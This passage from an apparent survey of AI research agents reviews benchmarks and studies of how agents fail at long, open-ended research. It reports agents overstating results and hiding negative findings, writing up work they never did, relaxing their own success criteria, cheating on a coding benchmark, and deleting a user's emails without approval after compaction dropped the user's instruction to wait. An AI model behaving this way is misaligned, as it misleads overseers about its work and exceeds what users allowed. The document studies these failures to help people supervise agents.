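One could object that TasteVal measures skill at raising a number rather than research taste, because every task comes with a problem, a measure of progress and validation data that closely resemble the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn's own finding that models have improved mainly by getting better at tuning and adapting existing methods supports this objection.

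Some accounts of the benchmark overstate what it measures. For example, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes its trend as growth in AI's ability to "self-direct research", which is much broader than choosing experiments for a given task.

In TasteVal's defence, the experts worked with the same scores and the same Coder. A researcher can reach a score with less computing only by choosing more informative experiments or learning more from them, and both are part of taste. But Fable 5.1 was probably more efficient than the experts and worse at judging whether a result was significant. A high multiplier is therefore poor evidence that a model could be trusted with a question that is mainly about whether a result is significant.

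Jaffe and Sherburn list several other limits. The tasks need only one processor and usually take less than ten minutes to score, while the largest AI projects use far more computing power and run many experiments in parallel. METR has a list of 16 features that make tasks messy, and by the researchers' own rating, TasteVal's tasks average 7.5 of them, about twice as many as the tasks in an earlier METR benchmark. But TasteVal's tasks don't have some of the features that the researchers consider most important in real research, such as the absence of a clean score.

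The results may also understate what models can do, because the researchers spent little effort improving the scaffold and gave the models a budget lower than the cost of the experts.

TasteVal doesn't measure how well models choose problems. If models improve more slowly at this, forecasts that apply the three-month doubling time to research taste as a whole will overestimate how fast it improves. Some forecasters who use taste this way helped design the benchmark, and other researchers can't easily repeat the measurements because the tasks are private.

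### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn removed the visible score from four of the tasks to find out how much models depend on it. In these "messy" versions, the Researcher had no validation data, validation scores or scoring program, and its only information about scoring was that a hidden score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with a visible score | Multiplier with a hidden score | Share retained |
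|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

This is the closest to a controlled comparison of verifiable and open-ended work, because the models, Coder, budget and underlying problems stayed the same. The multiplier fell by about half for both models, but neither drop is statistically significant. The agreement between the two models adds little evidence, since both attempted the same four tasks and an unusual task would affect both.

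The experts did not attempt the messy versions, so the table compares a model that can't see its score with an expert who could. An expert without a score might have slowed down just as much.

The models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of the training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. The task of choosing web text in nine languages, which may or may not have been one of the four, shows how such a test can go wrong. The training pool is raw web text but the final score uses clean text, so a test set taken from the pool would reward the Researcher for keeping spam and menus. Before an agent spends much of its budget, a supervisor should ask what the agent's own test would reward by mistake.

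Even with the score hidden, these tasks are far from fully open, because the agent still receives a well-defined problem and knows that its result will be scored numerically. Jaffe and Sherburn also avoided making the revised task descriptions so vague that success would depend on luck. By contrast, in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer and then persuade an expert that they had found one.

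With a doubling time of three months, halving the multiplier is equivalent to losing about three months of progress, which seems small next to the failures in the shadow evaluations. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that much of the difficulty of open-ended research lies in work that the agent didn't have to do even in the messy versions.

### Designing a study with no score at all

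Hall and Myers tested whether models can design convincing studies without an automatic score. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 15 times each, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about politics.

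GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released in 2026 produced designs that won more often than they lost. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, situations in which circumstances outside the researcher's control create groups that can be fairly compared. Their questions were mostly weaker than Snyder's, though this finding is less certain than the one about designs because the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better.

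The result shows that a model can write a persuasive design without a score to guide it. But nobody ran the studies, and Si and colleagues found that AI-written ideas lost their advantage over human ones once people tested them. Many of Snyder's papers were also decades old, and the models had read summaries of 22 of them as examples of good work.

The results were much worse in a case where agents did carry out their own design. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* (July 2026) describes a project in which agents had to train an open model to lead their group. The group included GPT-5.5, two versions of Claude Opus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, and could choose the model, the training data and the kind of leader. AI Digest, which runs the project, has a log of the finished leader at work on 29 May, so the agents predate the strongest models in TasteVal.

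The agents' first training set had 35 examples, ten made up by Opus 4.7 and 25 taken from the group's message history. No later set had more than 89, although the agents could easily have written more and even simple changes in behaviour usually need hundreds or thousands. They also picked a very small model, Qwen3-8B. On the tenth attempt they got it running in the group, where it sent a chat message but could not use any other tool.

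On the third day, the staff told the agents to use the most capable model available, which was another copy of Kimi K2.6. The agents prompted the existing Kimi to behave like their ideal leader and trained the new copy on 22 of its answers. The trained copy worked well enough to direct the others for 20 hours while they built a dashboard of the group's activity.

The agents' main mistake was not deciding how to tell whether the training had worked. A short trial of Qwen3-8B before any training would probably have shown that it was too weak for the job. Opus 4.7 invented ten scenarios with ideal answers that could have served as a test, but the agents trained on them instead. AI Village also questions whether training on the 22 answers was any better than putting them in Kimi's prompt. One comparison between a trained copy and a prompted one would have answered that.

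The agents concentrated on making the training quick and cheap, although nobody had asked them to. AI Village suggests they may have been attempting the smallest version of the task that would satisfy the request. Their long history together could also have influenced them, since separate copies of some of the same models gave more thoughtful descriptions of a good leader. It is hard to tell from a single run. A year earlier, agents in the same project had made the opposite mistake. They planned a human-subjects experiment with 90 experimental conditions when they had no laboratory, no funding and no way to recruit the 200 or more participants it needed.

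## Weighing evidence, answering criticism and dropping dead ends

AI Village's agents never decided how to tell whether their training had worked. Agents that do run a proper test must still interpret the result. Suppose a team expects a small language model to learn more from a little clean text than from a lot of messy text, but the model trained on clean text scores worse. The score alone fits four explanations, each of which calls for a different response. If the filter is faulty, the team should repair it and repeat the test. If the models were too small to show a difference, the team needs a stronger test. If clean text helps with grammar but not with facts, the team has reason to reframe the question. If the idea is wrong, the team should abandon it.

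### Whether results change an agent's conclusions

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examines how agents used evidence in more than 25,000 runs. The runs paired three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two simple scaffolds in eight areas of science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent has a limited sample of a solution and must identify the metal ions in it by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids.

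The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and link the steps that depended on each other. The sample contained 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
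| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

A run counts toward the 68% if it leaves a single result unused, even an unimportant one. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of runs on the routine tasks, where they generally did well, and in 60% of runs on the tasks that required hypotheses. The three models are also old.

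In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer models by changing the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, but they also answered 83% correctly with no data. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs. They passed the full test in 41% of runs, answering correctly at first, reacting when the evidence was removed, and following it when it was reversed.

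The agents could analyse the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents' knowledge of biology had apparently interfered with their reading of the data. In most of the runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, so it probably wasn't distrusting the data for contradicting established biology, as a scientist reasonably might. The multiple-choice format explains some of the other failures, because an agent with no evidence left still had to choose an answer. Offering "the data are insufficient" as an option more than halved the credit for the old answer. A supervisor can hide informative names where the analysis doesn't need them and always allow "we can't tell" as a result.

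### Failures in 800 research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) catalogues a much broader range of failures. The team built 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields. Each task described what researchers already believed and what remained unexplained, but withheld the source paper's findings. Seventy tasks were open-ended and 30 had a target score. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, with a four-hour limit, and the team labelled the failures in four steps.

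1. Experts read complete runs, including the code, logs and data, and noted every failure they saw without starting from a list.
2. They grouped the failures into patterns until further reading produced no new ones. This gave 45 patterns.
3. Three experts separately labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds. Their final agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
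4. An agent running Claude Opus 5 labelled all 800 runs. It could open every file and repeat calculations. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript.

Each pattern has a root cause and a stage at which the failure appears. Six patterns belong to planning, six to finding literature, eight to execution, seven to analysis, four to writing and six to the agent's review of its own work. The other eight span several stages. The table shows the four root causes.

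| Root cause | Patterns | Share of all failures | Most frequent pattern, with share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and alignment | 13 | 33.5% | Overclaiming and hiding negative results (78.1%) |
| Grounding and faithfulness | 12 | 31.0% | Conclusions that don't follow from the method (77.5%) |
| Cognitive depth and adaptability | 13 | 27.6% | Finding a serious flaw and not fixing it (82.5%) |
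| Engineering robustness | 7 | 7.9% | Code faults and unstable calculations (25.8%) |

Other common patterns were code that differed from the method in the report (72.1%), tests that were circular or relied on shortcuts (69.0%), and measures that did not reflect the research goal (68.1%).

Fei and colleagues trace the first three root causes to a missing "metacognitive loop", in which an agent checks its output against its findings, revises it when it doesn't hold up, and checks whether its method was sound. In a grounding failure, the agent never compares its report with the files in its own directory. In the most common depth failure, it finds the problem but changes nothing. In an integrity failure, it never checks whether its method was legitimate. This description is useful, but it doesn't explain why agents skip these steps.

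The percentages are probably too high. Fei and colleagues told the judging agent to find 25 to 40 issues per run, and a program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28. A judge with that quota would find many faults in good human research too. The research agents' instructions also encouraged the most common failure. Agents were asked to finish the report, then add a review naming its weakest point. They were also asked to hedge their conclusions where the evidence was weak, but not asked to fix the flaw. The order of the patterns is therefore more informative than the percentages.

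The same patterns were common in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the models are at fault, not any particular scaffold. Their data can't show this, because each model ran in only one scaffold: six in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. GPT-5 mini gave up too early in 44% of its runs, compared with 6% to 23% for the models in Claude Code, but either the model or the scaffold could have caused the difference.

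Ríos-García and colleagues ran every model in both their scaffolds. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But the two scaffolds differed only in how the model expressed its actions, so the result provides little evidence about scaffolds that add independent reviewers or compulsory checks.

### Failures that agents can and cannot see

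A check can catch a failure only if something in the record reveals it. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures on this basis. It describes Agon, a research system in which some agents produce ideas, experiments and papers while others criticise them, and lists 22 kinds of failure from thousands of rounds of work in more than ten fields.

- Visible failures, such as a crash or an absurd number, need no special scrutiny. The team lists six.
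- Partially visible failures are ones that a general-purpose agent with no memory of the project could find by inspecting all the files. There are six of these too.
- Invisible failures are ones that only a human scientist who knows the field would notice. There are ten.

"Moving the goalposts" is a partly visible failure in which an agent that keeps missing its target relaxes the definition of success. A fresh agent could discover this by comparing the new definition with the old one. In an invisible failure from robotics, a trained robot never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, but the log recorded every attempt as a normal completion and no agent noticed anything wrong.

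These categories are one team's judgement, and the team applies them inconsistently, listing giving up after a first failure as visible in one table and invisible in another. The distinction between visible and invisible failures still helps in choosing a remedy. If an agent writes down a flaw, software can hold back the report until the agent deals with it. But when an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing to compare with the first, so a person or another agent has to supply the alternative.

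### Rejecting an idea on a weak test

In one of the 800 runs, MiniMax M3 tested a method for teaching a robot to grasp objects in a bin. The original paper had reported success rates of 82% to 91%. The agent shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes over the data instead of 139. The method failed on all 50 test bins, and the agent declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form".

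How much a failed test should count depends on its power, which is the probability that the test succeeds if the idea is right. If the idea's prior probability is p, the power is w, and a wrong idea passes with probability α, then after a failure the idea's probability is

p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 − α)].

Suppose p is 50% and α is 5%. With a power of 90%, a failed test lowers the idea's probability to about 10%. With a power of 30%, the probability falls only to 42%, so the agent has learned very little.

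MiniMax M3's report listed the differences in image size, data and training that made its test weak. A supervisor who sees such a list next to the word "falsified" should ask for a positive control, a case where the right answer is already known. If the control fails too, the problem is in the test. It also helps to measure the noise first, as the strongest human experts in TasteVal did.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent record how strongly it believes each hypothesis and link every change to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work ran tests but never explicitly revised a belief. With the protocol, a reader can quickly find the experiment that led the agent to reject a hypothesis and judge whether it was strong enough, but the protocol doesn't make the experiment stronger.

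### Generalising from a few failed attempts

In one task, GLM-5.2 had to restore degraded images. When a strong published model ran very slowly and then hung, the agent concluded that the leading models of this type were broken or impractical on its processor, and it submitted a weaker model that missed the target. Leftover processes from jobs the agent had killed had caused the problem. The agent noted this at one point but did not go back to the stronger models.

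The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake when it took six failed signals as evidence that no signal could work. If one in ten possible signals works, six chosen at random will all fail 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Even if 39% of them work, all six will fail about one time in twenty. An agent's attempts also tend to resemble each other, so six of them provide less evidence than six independent attempts would.

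An agent that writes "cannot" or "no method" after a few failed attempts may be claiming too much, especially if it hasn't found out why each attempt failed. It should limit its conclusion to what it tried, unless it has an argument that covers every case, as the human TabPFN researchers had for the limits of their own alarm.

A scaffold can enforce some of this. *Phronix* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent mark an approach as falsified only after measuring it on held-out cases. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a research environment where agents spent effort trying to prove that already doubtful methods were hopeless. This was one of several time-consuming tasks that rarely led to discoveries, and Station's instructions tell agents to check whether they are spending most of their time on such work.

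### Answering criticism with caveats

Another agent in the study by Fei and colleagues was asked to test whether a simple model could predict a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model won by 22.4%. But the network had hardly learned anything and did little better than always predicting the average. Reviewing its own paper, the agent wrote that the network was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4%. Retraining the network or adding a comparison with a trivial forecast would have taken little work. The agents in the shadow evaluations also tended to answer serious objections with caveats.

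A reader can detect this failure by comparing the abstract with the limitations and the review. If the main result is meaningless according to the review and the abstract still presents it as a finding, the agent has not dealt with the criticism. Fei and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could reject such a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

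*Into the Unknown* provides evidence that a weaker remedy, asking an agent to check its own work, is not enough if the agent also decides when the checking is finished. Ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, set 15 open problems and listed every condition a paper had to meet. Whenever an agent stopped, the scaffold restarted it to do this check, for up to five rounds or until the agent judged the work complete. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

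Accepting every criticism causes a different problem, which Sun and colleagues call "obedient refinement". In their example, a reviewing agent read only the abstract of an earlier paper and wrongly claimed that it conflicted with a new idea. The agent developing the idea changed it without checking the claim. After several such rounds, only a safe and uninteresting benchmark remained. An agent should check whether a criticism is correct before acting on it. If it is, the agent should fix the problem or withdraw the claim, and add a caveat only when the main claim survives.

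### Local repair where a restart is needed

Qwen3.7-Max worked on diagnosing how batteries wear out. It read a paper that did this by fitting curves to voltage measurements and acknowledged that the method worked, but built its own physical model to answer a different question. When the results contradicted its hypothesis, it reinterpreted them within that physical model and never tried the curve fitting. When it reviewed its own work, it criticised a secondary number but did not consider whether it was answering the right question.

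In a long research project, each repair can look reasonable, which makes it hard to see when to stop. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent through a long project to improve a model's design. After some quick gains, the agent spent a long time on plausible variations that almost never helped. Progress resumed only when the agent could take a wider range of actions. The case study attributes the agent's preference for small changes mainly to its workflow, though a single project can't establish that.

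Repetition is the clearest sign that an agent needs to backtrack. The Phronix system ends a task when two attempts in a row fail in the same way, or when the agent repeats a fix. It also records which step of the plan each attempt reached, so failing at step four after failing at step two counts as progress, even though neither attempt passed a test.

Chandran and colleagues argue that when failures repeat, the agent should change its hypothesis and not just its settings. The critic in their Amazon project similarly redirected the main agent to its input data. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agent can restart completely by handing the question to a fresh subagent.

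Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues gives indirect evidence for a clean restart. They began new runs with part of an earlier run already in the record. On the routine tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to help. On the harder tasks, agents improved only when they inherited almost the whole successful run. Inheriting part of a failed run made little difference on routine tasks but lowered success on the others. This suggests that a record of failure can make an agent perform worse, and that a good first step isn't enough for an agent that can't manage the rest. A direct comparison between restarting and continuing to repair would be more convincing.

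### Giving up too early

Telling agents to abandon ideas sooner can easily make them give up too early. One run of Qwen3.7-Max ended after about 65 seconds, when the agent had written a hypothesis and said it was ready for its next instruction. Sun and colleagues describe agents that drop an idea after one negative result, although the first version of an experiment often fails because of a bug. If there is a 60% chance that a bug would make a good idea fail, the test's power is at most 40%, and one failure lowers the probability that the idea is good from 50% to only about 39%.

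The same researchers describe a less obvious way of quitting, in which an agent that has failed several times declares the project ready to write up. This looks like progress, so a supervisor should compare the finished experiments with the original plan before accepting a draft.

In the 800 runs, agents persisted with a dead end in 20.2% of cases and stopped too early in 16.1%. The same models tended to make both errors. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.7-Max had the two highest rates of each, and the rank correlation between the two rates across all eight models is about 0.7. Eight models are too few to be sure, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in these labels than in most others. Still, weaker agents seem to be bad at judging when to switch, and a general instruction to be more or less persistent probably would not fix that.

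In FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail*, an older comparison of web research tools, Perplexity's tool kept searching until it found the original source of a statistic, on a question where OpenAI's tool gave up. On another question, Perplexity's tool ran essentially the same search six times without success.

An outside check can at least keep an agent from stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop that prevents an agent from finishing before it has searched enough. In one run, the loop made the agent test combinations it had skipped. In another, it stopped the agent from settling on a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. The first run still ended with the baseline as its answer, so the extra tests only gave stronger support for a negative result.

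In Station, the agent periodically reviews its last 50 time steps for both errors. It asks whether it has been changing direction after a few failures without understanding them, and whether it has been studying a hopeless method endlessly. It then writes its own policy for when to change direction and saves it in its memory. A fixed limit is simpler. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks, includes a test in which a good agent should recognise a dead end after five rounds of failed tuning, when the loss has stopped changing. That limit is sensible for tuning, where the rounds are much alike, but it would be a bad rule for a new method, whose first five failures may come from five different bugs.

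## Managing time, budget and instructions on long projects

An agent can stick to a limit of five failed rounds only if it can track how many have failed. This is easy on a task of a few minutes, because everything the agent has read and done fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A project of several days produces far more text than that. The agent also has to divide its time, tokens and processors among competing lines of work.

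### How agents lose their instructions

When the record of a run nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold shortens the record, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. The scaffold counts the tokens in the record. Most scaffolds start compaction when the window is 90% to 95% full.
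2. The model writes a summary of its work so far.
3. The scaffold discards the record and starts a new one with the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the window fills again, the model summarises everything in it, including the earlier summary.

A detail that one summary omits is therefore missing from every later one, unless the agent can find it in a file.

Salle and colleagues measured these losses on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The first message gives three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the scaffold's prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Losses accumulated more slowly after the first summary. If every summary had lost 31% of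 the remaining rules, as the first did, only about 3% would have survived ten rounds, but about 36% did. This comparison is rough because the mix of models changes over the sequence of summaries. The models also differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

An agent's score may not reveal that it lost rules during compaction. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 hardly changed the results, because the agents could recover their progress from their files. The rules were not saved in those files. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

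In the shadow evaluations, the agents broke rules on exploration time and paper length, which were mostly about how to work. Compaction is a plausible cause of this instruction drift, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test it. Compaction can't explain every broken rule, since the agents that cheated on ProgramBench started cheating before their first compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary included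 it.

Agents rarely notice when they have lost information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 unusual project decisions, such as allowing seven retries instead of three. After three rounds of summarising, the model had lost 53% of them and carried on with the usual defaults without expressing any doubt. A research agent could similarly return to a setting it had rejected for good reason days earlier.

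### ResearchGym

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested agents on longer projects that a program could still score. They chose five papers honoured at leading AI conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper had improved on. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to different datasets or settings. One sub-task in each task is the main target.

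The main agent ran on GPT-5 and made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It could run the scoring script at any time. It beat the strongest baseline on the main target in one of 15 runs (6.7%) and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, its runs averaged 31% accuracy and the best reached 80%, below the 87% scored by the baseline already in its files.

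The successful run also beat the published method, from an ICML spotlight paper, on average but on only one of two measures. The task was to explain which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. The agent scored 0.589 on one measure, compared with 0.463 for the paper. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the paper (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Averaged over the two measures, it was about 7% better than the paper and 11.5% better than the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues observe that in this run the agent tracked its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating work.

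They also varied the set-up. The table gives the average score as a fraction of the published method's, counting an invalid result as zero.

| Agent | Score relative to the paper | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5, told the paper's main idea | 0.53 | 56.2% |
| GPT-5, with a tool for parallel jobs | 0.13 | 11.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 62.6% |

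Claude Code and Codex had twice the time and money. The checkers threw out one of Claude Code's results because the result combined scores from two incompatible versions of its method.

Agents did better when they knew the right idea, but still didn't beat the baselines. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out the research limited the agents more than thinking of a method did.

- **Impatience.** Agents kept patching the first approach that ran. In more than 20 runs on the task about learning new categories, every proposed method followed the same basic recipe.
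- **Poor use of time.** Agents started expensive runs before checking their code and left too little time for final scoring. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries and the results did not improve.
- **Overconfidence.** One agent described its system as being "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. A crucial component had never produced any data.
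- **Badly coordinated parallel runs.** One agent started three jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.
- **Context limits.** As the record filled up, agents made more faulty tool calls and invented more details, and their summaries lost important information.

An agent can also wait far too long for a job. One of Claude Code's training runs crashed, and its log stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noticed the old timestamp, but decided that the computer was probably delaying the output. A supervisor can prevent this with a small program that raises an alarm when the count of completed training steps stops rising. Telling agents to watch for stalled jobs did not solve the problem.

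These models are old, and newer ones do better on related work. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had six models improve a small language model and its scaffold on five benchmarks, with $500 of services for each. Claude Opus 5 did best, closing an average of 48% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one. In mathematics, it raised the score from 31.67% to 97.78%, closing 97% of the gap. The task was easier, though, because the starting system was deliberately basic and RSIGym supplied the infrastructure for training and testing.

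### Judging time and money

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model processes tokens and has no direct sense of passing time. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that agents misjudge durations even when they have timestamps. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents learn how long work takes from human writing, and don't realise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

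*BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can predict their own budget use. It records a complete run, then shows the same agent the run up to each stage and asks how much more budget it will need. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, agents underestimated more often than they overestimated, and weaker models were more optimistic.

Such optimism could lead to either of the budget failures in the shadow evaluations. An agent that thinks little work remains may stop with most of its money unspent, as the Opus agents did, or spend freely on early experiments and run out, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The RSIGym agents could check their balance at any time, yet their spending ranged from 6.5% to 83.3% of the allowance, and agents that spent more did not tend to rank higher. Doubling the budget improved results in three of the four cases Meng and colleagues tried.

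### A board game and thirty attempts

An agent on a long project should also get better as it goes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested this in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the opening part of the game 30 times. It let the models keep notes and told them that only the last fifth of the games would count.

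The models' scores did not improve and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert player achieved. The models repeatedly took avoidable damage, which shortens the game. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lasted about 7.7 rounds per in-game day, compared with about 15 for the expert and 5.3 for random play. The models also experimented very little. Before each game, a player builds a deck of cards, and decks fall into at least 32 broad types. Each model used one type in at least half of its practice games. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

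Kirgis and colleagues cite this result to support their own findings, but it no longer fully holds for newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes later tests that compare an agent's score after ten games with its score when it has only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human player, even after Epoch AI banned a card that let it bypass much of the game's strategy.

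An outside audit found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of general strategies, which helps explain the early failures. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes.

### Length and open-endedness

ResearchGym and the board game both have automatic scores, so a missing score can't explain the agents' failures on them. Stalled jobs, forgotten rules and misjudged budgets can affect any long project, and a supervisor should expect them even when the goal is clear.

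In the shadow evaluations, the lack of a score seems to have hurt Claude Opus 4.8 more than the length of the project. The model failed on both open-ended papers in six days, but it roughly matched the best human experts on TasteVal, where it had a visible score and up to 120 hours. The tasks also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

Memory loss may also do more damage in open-ended work. An agent that forgets what counts as progress on a scored task can run the scoring program again, but on an open-ended project the standard of evidence and the reasons for dropping an idea may exist only in the record. This is an inference, because Salle and colleagues did not measure how the lost instructions affected the final work.

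### Practical measures

**Checkpoints** let an agent recover its place after compaction or a crash. A talk summarised by AI Engineer describes a common pattern for software projects, in which the first session creates a list of features, a progress file and a version-controlled repository. Every later session starts by reading the progress file, and a feature counts as finished only when it passes its tests. The evidence that checkpoints help is indirect. More frequent compaction lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers from about 0.60 to 0.38, but made little difference on ProgramBench, where nearly all of its progress was in files. A research project has no tests to mark a hypothesis as finished, so its progress file should record what the agent tried, what happened and why it moved on.

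**External notes** help only if the agent chooses what matters and keeps them short and accurate. At Amazon, notes reduced the repeated experiments but did not end them. When Salle and colleagues saved the full record to a file before each compaction, no model did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

**Repeating the rules** has the strongest evidence. In the email experiment, restating the rule once after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Wang and colleagues then built a tool that stores the user's rules separately and adds them to every summary. It preserved more than 90% of the rules in three kinds of conversation, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. Models then followed the rules in 93% to 96% of tests. Since an agent can still break a rule it has just read, software should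 enforce any rule a program can check, such as a page limit or a ban on deleting files.

Rereading instructions can't give an agent good judgement. In the repeat of the TabPFN project, Codex on every turn read a file containing nearly all the instructions, but its paper was still poor.

**Restarting with a clean context** means giving a fresh agent a structured handover note instead of a summary of the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends this for agents that lose coherence as the context window fills, or that rush to finish because they think they are near its limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed in this way, and restarts fixed the problem. But Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this case to warn that such fixes can become outdated as models improve.

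The best time to compact also depends on the model. On the board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context window. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. A supervisor should try both settings on a short project before starting a long one, and test them again after changing models.

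## Judging whether the research succeeded

There are four main ways to judge whether an agent's finished project is any good, and the same work can pass by one and fail by another.

| Method | Cost | Main strength | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Almost nothing per run, once someone has built the scorer | Gives the same verdict every time, so it can compare many agents | Passes work that meets the test but not its purpose |
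| AI reviewer | Minutes, and from nothing to about $60 per review | Fast enough to use on every draft | Approves weak work, or buries a fatal flaw among trivial ones |
| Blind peer review | Hours of each reviewer's time, and often months of waiting | Reviewers don't know that an AI wrote the paper | Decides many cases partly by luck, and hides failed attempts |
| Grading by experts who know the question | Days per paper | Finds errors that only a specialist would notice | May favour the expert's own approach, and covers very few papers |

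### Code that passes its tests

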